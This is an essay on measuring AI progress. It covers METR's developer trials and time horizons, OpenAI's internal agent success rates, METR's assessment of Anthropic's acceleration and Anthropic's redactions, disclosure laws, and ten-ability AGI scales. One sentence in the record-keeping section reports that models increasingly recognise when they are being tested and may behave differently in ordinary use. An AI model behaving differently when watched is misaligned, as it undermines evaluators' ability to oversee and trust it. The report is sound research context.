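An experiment could separate length from the other causes of difficulty. Researchers could take one kind of task, such as repairing a program, and lengthen it by adding equally hard faults that must be fixed in order. If success fell as steeply as it does across METR's suite, length would be the main cause. If it fell more slowly, much of the trend would reflect the kinds of work that happen to be long in METR's suite, and researchers would have less reason to expect the same curve for month-long projects or for work outside software.

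## Do gains on tests appear in real work?

A model can improve at tasks that a program can check without improving as much at the other work people do. For example, *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

### Why tests and work differ

People often work out what they want only after seeing a first attempt. A manager who asks for a summary of the year's sales may realise on reading it that she needed the figures by region. Tests rarely include such requests, because a scoring program needs a fixed standard. Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, adds that the tasks in a job depend on one another and that people can disagree about whether a job was done well.

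METR makes its test tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both models and people, but notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. An employee who remembers why a customer rejected a design last year won't propose it again, but a model without that knowledge might.

Test scores also leave out the time it takes to find and repair mistakes. Suppose a person delegates a task to AI and has to do it from scratch whenever the AI fails. On average, the person spends:

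time with AI = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

Here *c* is the time needed to brief the AI and check its work, *p* is the AI's success rate, and *T* is the time the person would take alone. If the task takes three hours, and briefing and checking take 30 minutes, a success rate of 23% saves 11 minutes on average. A success rate of 46% saves 53 minutes, so doubling the success rate increases the time saved almost fivefold. But if briefing and checking take 90 minutes, the person loses time even at 46%.

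Unnoticed mistakes can cost more than the task itself. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* argues that real tasks often require a success rate of at least 95%.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

In programming, people can review code that has been tested to see whether passing the tests means it is ready to use. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real problems from open-source projects. Its code passed tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR also reviewed code by hand for faults in its main function, tests, documentation, formatting and general quality, and found none of it ready to use as it was. Even code that passed every test needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task.

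In March 2026, METR applied a similar check to SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed AI-written fixes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. METR also had them review human fixes and allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human contributor, had no chance to revise their code after feedback. Some of the rejected fixes might have needed only a small change.

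At that rate, a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified would produce acceptable fixes for about 40% of the tasks. Progress on the test can still be real. If maintainers always accept half of the fixes that pass, a model that doubles its score also doubles its acceptable fixes.

### Do developers finish sooner?

METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 of whether AI saves developers time. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

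In one trial, developers took 19% longer when they used AI. Before the trial, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Developers' own estimates are therefore weak evidence of how much time AI saves. The result applies to people who knew their projects very well, and AI may help newcomers more.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. It also concludes that the raw data probably understate the speedup, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, when they expected AI to speed up that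 work.

Leaving out such tasks can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut five of them to 20 minutes but not help with the others. AI would save her a third of her total time, but if she submits only the other five tasks to the trial, METR will find no saving.

Developers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. If three tasks run side by side and all finish after 90 minutes, each appears to have taken 90 minutes, although the developer finished one every 30 minutes on average. The second trial is good evidence that the earlier slowdown no longer applies, but it does not reliably measure the speed-up. METR is now looking at other methods, including automated analysis of records of agents' work.

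### Professional documents and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval, a test launched in autumn 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare the AI's document with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts judged at least as good as the professional's in about 48% of cases. By December, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

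The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

These first results came out within about a month of each other, so the difference between 48% and 2.5% comes mainly from what the tests require. GDPval supplies the background files and sets a well-specified task. A Remote Labor Index project often requires several kinds of files, specialised software and visual judgment, and a single serious fault can make the whole delivery unacceptable. The first results are now more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to current systems. But a forecaster who followed only one of the tests at the time could easily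 have misjudged how much paid work AI could do.

### What OpenAI found in its own research

OpenAI can study real work directly because its researchers use its coding agents every day. In September, it described how it had measured the agents' success from January to July, using session records that covered most use by its research staff. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

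Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes could make a large difference to the reported success rate. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear. The reported rate would be 46% (30 of 65), but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

OpenAI updated the method for its November report. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that these lengths are estimates and that nobody timed people on the tasks. If OpenAI's estimates are about as accurate as METR's, many will be wrong by a factor of two or more.

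The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. This breakdown combines figures from OpenAI with two that iXBT, a Russian technology site, gives in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
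| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Because of these differences, a change in what researchers delegate can raise the overall success rate even if the agents do not improve. If monitoring makes up 20% of the delegated tasks and writing serving code 80%, agents succeed on 36% of them. If monitoring rises to 40%, they succeed on 47%. OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from changes in delegation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes could also lower the rate, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI could separate the effect of delegation from improvement in the agents by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks from March.

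Other evidence, which does not depend on an AI classifier, suggests that the agents did become more useful. Posts to one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical support declined during 2026, apparently without moving to another channel. One team stopped holding help sessions. Researchers seem to be getting answers from agents instead of colleagues.

Success also does not mean that the agents can do research without people, since more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

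People also supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Post-training and safety monitoring staff still credited people with all the key ideas in their work. This fits METR's finding that models do poorly on tasks that require research judgement.

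### Naam's case that benchmarks mislead

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that time horizons from benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of tasks AI can complete at work. At the 80% success rate he uses, the horizon is about nine minutes in Google DeepMind's data, which it published for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. For OpenAI, Naam gets 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

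He compares these figures with the horizons that today's best models would probably reach on METR's test. He extrapolates those horizons from ECI scores, since a gain of about five ECI points doubles the 80% horizon among models METR has tested. The results are roughly six hours, which is 41 times as long as Google's horizon, and nine hours, which is 33 times as long as OpenAI's. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

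An error of five ECI points in the extrapolation would halve or double this gap, but a large gap also remains with METR's own measurements. In Naam's version of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, 15 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 27 times Google's.

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If horizons at work and on tests both doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest doubling time, a 33-fold gap would mean that AI reaches a given horizon at work about 18 months after reaching it on the test. If horizons grow more slowly at work than on tests, that delay keeps getting longer.

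OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's formula can turn the rates for the two groups of tasks into horizons, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths (the geometric means of two and four hours, and of four and eight):

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

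The 80% horizon hardly grew, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon grew only somewhat more slowly than METR's. These numbers are very approximate because they come from just two groups of tasks. The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% horizons, since they are far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them. Naam's own 80% figure is better supported, because he could also use OpenAI's results for shorter tasks. Still, the calculation suggests that his claim of slow growth depends largely on the success rate he chose, because agents improved quickly at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

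That unreliability matters to anyone who wants to hand work over without checking it. But it may come partly from causes that better models cannot remove, such as contradictory instructions or a server that is down. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for these failures, and he reports that uncertainty about the adjustment does not change his main conclusions.

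### Are the horizons comparable?

METR's and OpenAI's human times may refer to different kinds of people. METR times newcomers. On problems in its own code, similar newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. In its September post, OpenAI describes its times only as what "a human" would take. If OpenAI meant its own researchers, a 16-minute task might take METR's contractors between 80 minutes and almost five hours, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam accepts that familiarity could account for a factor of up to ten, which would still leave threefold and fourfold gaps.

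The standards for success differ too. On METR's tasks, a program usually checks a finished result that the model produced alone. Judging by the maintainers' reviews, automatic tests are often too lenient. OpenAI's November figures count only what agents completed without human intervention. But a researcher might step in because she has changed her mind or wants to save the agent a few minutes, and a task that ends well after one short correction is still useful. Part of the gap therefore comes from METR's test overstating practical ability, as Naam says, and part may come from OpenAI's measure understating it.

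The comparison is even harder because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) says the 46% covers only delegated tasks. If researchers keep the work they think AI would do badly, the agents' success rate on all research tasks is lower than 46%, and Naam's gap is too small. But delegating a task takes little effort, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to iXBT's report. Researchers with spare agents may try them on tasks that will probably fail, because an occasional success makes the attempts worthwhile, and these attempts lower the success rate.

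A fair test would give the same tasks to agents, researchers who know the project, and skilled newcomers. Judges who don't know who did the work would then assess it. The tasks should be a random sample of everything the researchers need to do, including what they would normally keep for themselves. Without such a test, Naam's evidence is enough to reject the idea that a benchmark horizon of several hours means AI can reliably do several hours of an employee's work. It is much weaker evidence for an exact ratio or for slow progress. Naam also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before, which is another reason to be cautious about concluding that progress is slow.

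### What adoption and revenue add

People normally keep using a tool only if they find it helpful, so growing use is some evidence that AI does useful work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, reports that active users of Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest outside software development. The share of individual users who had asked Codex to do at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold.

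This last figure measures what people try, whether or not it works. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI also generated 13 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that total rises with longer answers and failed attempts as well as with useful work.

OpenAI's internal spending figures have a similar weakness. The median researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost about $2,400 at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. The researchers do not pay this bill, so they have less reason than a customer to stop when the results are not worth the price. A survey of 101 research staff addressed value more directly. To keep their agents for three months, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. But the choice was hypothetical, and METR's first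 trial showed that developers can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work.

Agents can also do much more work without progress speeding up as much. Between May and October, the agents' working time per researcher rose 11-fold. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI since August 2025, while Epoch estimates a gain of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. The two rates cover different periods, and the latest increases in agent use may not have had time to affect new models. OpenAI points out that people, computing power and the tasks hardest to automate can limit the pace of research even when agents write code much faster.

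Revenue is better evidence of value than use alone because customers are spending their own money. But revenue depends on price. If a company halves its prices and customers use three times as much, revenue rises by only 50%. Revenue can also grow because firms are experimenting or expect better models later, and it does not show which abilities customers are paying for.

Slow adoption does not show that AI is weak, either. Johnston and colleagues found that almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, while use elsewhere is lower and more uneven. OpenAI's staff have some models that outsiders lack, but they also know the tool well, have colleagues to learn from and work in a company organised around it. A hospital or law firm may have to resolve privacy and liability issues, put its records into a usable form and decide who checks the results before it can use even an excellent system. These steps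 can take much longer than releasing a better model.

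## Can outsiders keep an accurate and lasting record?

OpenAI could measure its agents' success because it holds the records of their work. Everyone else has to judge AI progress from what companies publish and what independent testers find. To show a trend, someone must also keep collecting this information for years, using measures that stay comparable.

### Who keeps the public record

Besides the AI Index, Epoch AI and METR, government institutes now test AI models. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write the International AI Safety Report, which brings together published evidence for governments.

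| Record | What it covers | Updates | Who pays | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Publications, test results, investment, jobs, laws | Yearly | Stanford and sponsors, which have included Google and OpenAI | Mostly other organisations' data |
| Epoch AI's databases | Models, computing power, data centres, benchmark scores | Continual | Mainly philanthropic donors, plus commissioned work | Company disclosures, estimates and Epoch's own tests |
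| METR's tracker | Time horizons | When METR has tested a new model | Donors | Access to models, private tasks, human timings |
| AISI and CAISI | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Irregular | Taxpayers | Largely voluntary cooperation from developers |
| International AI Safety Report | Abilities, risks and safeguards | Yearly, with shorter updates | Mainly the UK government | Published research |

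These records partly depend on one another. The AI Index takes its figures on notable models from Epoch, and the International AI Safety Report draws on both Epoch and METR. When they agree, their figures may come from a single measurement. An error at Epoch, or a decision there to stop updating a database, would also affect the AI Index and the Safety Report.

These organisations need access to models as well as money. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to models. Even with plenty of money, METR might therefore have to leave a model off its chart if the developer refused access. For a report covering early 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the International AI Safety Report warns that models increasingly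 recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Two records that lapsed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, started one of the first public collections of AI test results in June 2017. Peter Eckersley, its chief computer scientist, and his colleagues gathered scores from research papers on problems such as recognising images, playing video games and transcribing speech. They put the data on GitHub and invited other researchers to add to it. Eckersley left EFF the next year, and the updates stopped.

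Anyone can still download the scores that EFF collected, but the work of finding new results, checking them and adding them to the right chart has ended.

Papers with Code, a website founded in 2018, incorporated EFF's data and carried on much of this work. It linked papers to their code and kept tables of the best results on thousands of benchmarks. Facebook, now Meta, took over the site in 2019 and closed it in July 2025. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, then launched Trending Papers with Meta's support. The new site helps readers find popular papers and their code, but at launch it did not continue the old tables of results.

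Copies of the Papers with Code data survive. A researcher can still look up the best 2021 score on an image benchmark, but she may have to search the papers herself to find this year's. Epoch's benchmark database is more carefully checked but covers far fewer tests.

Each project depended on one organisation's willingness to keep paying for routine work, which grows as researchers publish more. Neither ended because its data was bad. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how researchers also keep replacing saturated tests. Even a perfectly maintained database can therefore end up with hundreds of short series and no long ones.

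### How to preserve a series

The simplest precaution is to date every version and keep the old ones. If an organisation corrects a score without saving the original, readers cannot tell whether the model improved or the measurement changed. Fortune found the altered figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra only because it had saved copies.

If testers also keep the tasks, the scoring program and the models' complete answers, they can regrade the old answers if someone later discovers a faulty question. Otherwise they would have to run the old models again, which may be impossible because developers regularly withdraw them from service. Models that anyone can download are useful reference points because their developers cannot withdraw existing copies.

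When a new test replaces an old one, the testers should run the same models on both, including weak models as well as strong ones. METR did this when it changed its task suite. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on the new suite was 1.1 times its old one and GPT-5's was 1.6 times, but the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell to 0.4 times its old horizon. If METR had compared only Opus 4.5, an analyst might have multiplied every old horizon by 1.1 and put that version of GPT-4 at 9.4 minutes instead of 3.6.

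### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Careful record-keeping cannot reveal results that companies keep private. The most detailed outside look at such results so far was METR's assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's report, available in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, describes how METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do AI research.

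thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it could see. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and historical data on training methods, computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The team based this judgement on all the evidence and did not fully agree on it.

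The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version still gave a figure of around two.

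Outsiders could not have made the same calculation, because it included three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. thezvi says someone looking only at released models could have seen one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in speed.

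The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a jump of this kind explains much of the result. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time improvement. After allowing for this, Ord estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Over a short period, a one-time jump is easy to confuse with faster progress. If an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one model adds an extra 10, the index rises by 20 points that year, just as it would if progress had doubled in speed. The difference would appear the next year, when the index would rise by 10 points after a one-time jump but by 20 if progress had doubled in speed.

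Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check whether the unpublished evidence resolves Ord's objection.

METR also said it might be overstating the acceleration, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It said it might instead be understating the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

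Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals'. If Anthropic was catching up, the result is weaker evidence about how fast the world's best AI is improving.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

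METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though it called this estimate very uncertain.

Suppose Anthropic now makes two units of progress in the time it used to take to make one. The speed-up is the extra unit. If AI accounts for 80% of that unit, other causes account for the remaining 0.2 units, so without AI's contribution Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

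The timing is consistent with AI having played a large role, since the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their work greatly, mostly by assisting people. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had answered them with little thought.

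Even if the estimate of 12 were right for those people, the whole company would not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work 12-fold, while the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The total time falls to about half, so the company progresses only about twice as fast.

### Did Anthropic buy the improvement?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggest instead that higher spending explains much of the gain. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, describes how this could be true despite METR's finding about training compute. Anthropic also needs inference compute, the computing power that models use while they work, for agents that write code, design experiments and produce training data. All the leading companies have greatly increased their inference compute since METR's baseline period.

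Anthropic had more money to spend. In the spring, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI.

The two explanations are compatible. If a company pays for ten times as many hours of agents' work and its research goes twice as fast, the speedup comes from both the AI's work and the higher spending. But the explanations lead to different forecasts. If each doubling in speed requires ten times as much agent time, two doublings require 100 times as much, and the company will eventually run out of money or chips. If better models get more done in each hour, research can keep speeding up without such large increases in spending.

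Comparing research progress with spending on agents would help show which explanation is closer to the truth. METR had data on both, but Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that Anthropic removed the breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms from the public version. The spending explanation therefore remains plausible. It is a good reason not to assume that each improvement will lead to a faster one, though it does not refute METR's finding that AI speeds up AI research.

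### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Xataka, the removed material included a breakdown of progress, estimates of how much training had sped up, forecasts for future models and an analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material and explain which findings depended on it.

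Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially valuable and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But it also means that companies may have the best reasons to hide the evidence outsiders most need.

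Redactions do not always matter this much. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI removed some details, but METR's Lucas Sato said this had not affected the conclusions. In the Anthropic report, METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

METR's track record gives some reason to trust it. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. According to thezvi, METR's team also had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. But METR's claims still need evidence, especially when its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

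In mid-October, before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced that it had also given METR employee-level access to its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Newer evaluators get less information, and those with the lowest level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

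AI companies still choose who evaluates them. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for its next investigation may hesitate to publish damaging findings, even if its contract allows it.

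### Anthropic's own measures of automation

Anthropic also publishes figures about itself. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of its AI research Claude does at different levels of independence. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of this work from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising. The figures below all describe AI's effect on Anthropic's research, but each measures something different:

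| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 average | Anthropic |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times what it would be without AI | The Indian Express |
| Share of research that Claude does from start to finish | From almost none to about a quarter | Rodriguez |
| Speed of improvement on benchmarks | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, quoted by thezvi |

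The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Some of the extra code may be for tools that nobody would have bothered to write before.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against treating the index as a measure of progress, because delegating a task to AI does not automate a whole process, and automating a process does not necessarily make research advance faster. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but products have reached users only moderately faster. He also notes that the index's highest level, at which AI would do a task with full autonomy, was still at 0%. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because much of their work lies between the tasks they can specify and hand over.

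METR's finding that Anthropic's models improve faster is some evidence against a strong version of this view. But the index would have been a poor way to detect the acceleration. METR dates the start of the acceleration to October 2025, and Claude was still doing almost no research from start to finish in early 2026. METR attributes the early acceleration largely to causes other than AI. It says AI's later contribution came mostly from helping people with their work, which the index's share of work led by Claude is not designed to capture.

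Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for the index. Outsiders could check the ratings if Anthropic gave them a random sample of tasks and records of what people and Claude did. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released real-world data as detailed as OpenAI's, which also makes it hard to compare the two companies.

### What companies have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to give regulators technical documentation on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties mainly concern models placed on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

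California's law, in force since January 2026, goes further on internal models. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. If a developer redacts a document it has to publish, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and keep the full version for five years, so investigators may be able to recover evidence later.

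New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. None of the three laws requires a company to publish its internal models' benchmark scores or rate of improvement.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how little a voluntary disclosure can tell readers. Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring if AI ever enabled it to make two years of progress in one, and it wrote in the report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was therefore true, but readers could not tell whether Anthropic was far below its threshold or almost at it. METR concluded that the report understated the acceleration overall, according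 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic disclosed more because it planned to sell shares to the public. A few days before METR's report, the company told investors in a filing that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Rodriguez says that a later filing announced that it had met the definition, partly because of what Anthropic expected from its next models. Companies that sell shares have to warn investors about important risks, so their filings can contain information that AI laws do not require them to publish. But these disclosures depend on a company's plans to raise money, and they are written for investors, who may not need the data behind a claim.

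Companies have generally become less open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about their data, computing power, models and use. The average score was about 41 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, because the researchers made the questions more demanding and included different companies. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

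In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures that would make the record more useful. These include how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, how the company divides its computing power and how much of its research budget goes to capital instead of labour. The last two would help test whether spending explains Anthropic's acceleration. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could estimate some of these figures from public sources, and that governments could collect the more sensitive ones confidentially and publish industry-wide totals.

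Totals would protect trade secrets better than individual reports, but not completely. If only two companies reported a figure, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. A slowdown at one company can also offset an acceleration at another, so governments would still need the individual reports, in the same form each year, to see a change like the one METR found at Anthropic.

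## Can a score show how far off general AI is?

METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but not how far they were from general AI. Most measures of AI progress, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons, have no value that corresponds to general AI. Some researchers have therefore designed scales that end at general AI, so that a model's score shows how much is still missing.

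### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues published the best-known of these scales in October 2025. A score of 100% means AGI, which they define as matching the abilities of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which guides the design of most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which results tend to rise and fall together.

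Each ability is worth 10 points:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 | 3 |
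| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe a historical event without making anything up | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 | 4 |
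| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 | 43 |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. A point in any of these areas adds the same amount to the total, although adding a new kind of input is a different achievement from learning to reason.

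Because the scale is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. The scale can therefore outlast any one benchmark, but two graders may disagree. It also has no measured human score for comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every area on the list, which is more than a college degree guarantees. A typical graduate might score well below 100%, in which case GPT-5 was closer to typical people than its 57% suggests.

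Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in taking the list from an existing theory, because nobody can drop an ability after seeing that a model lacks it. But the theory does not determine how much each ability should count. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44%.

### What an average hides

A model that scored 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would have an average of 90%. So would a model that scored 90% on everything. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, treats the two very differently:

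| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ten abilities at 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead. A model that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that penalises uneven scores. It uses a family of averages:

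average = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

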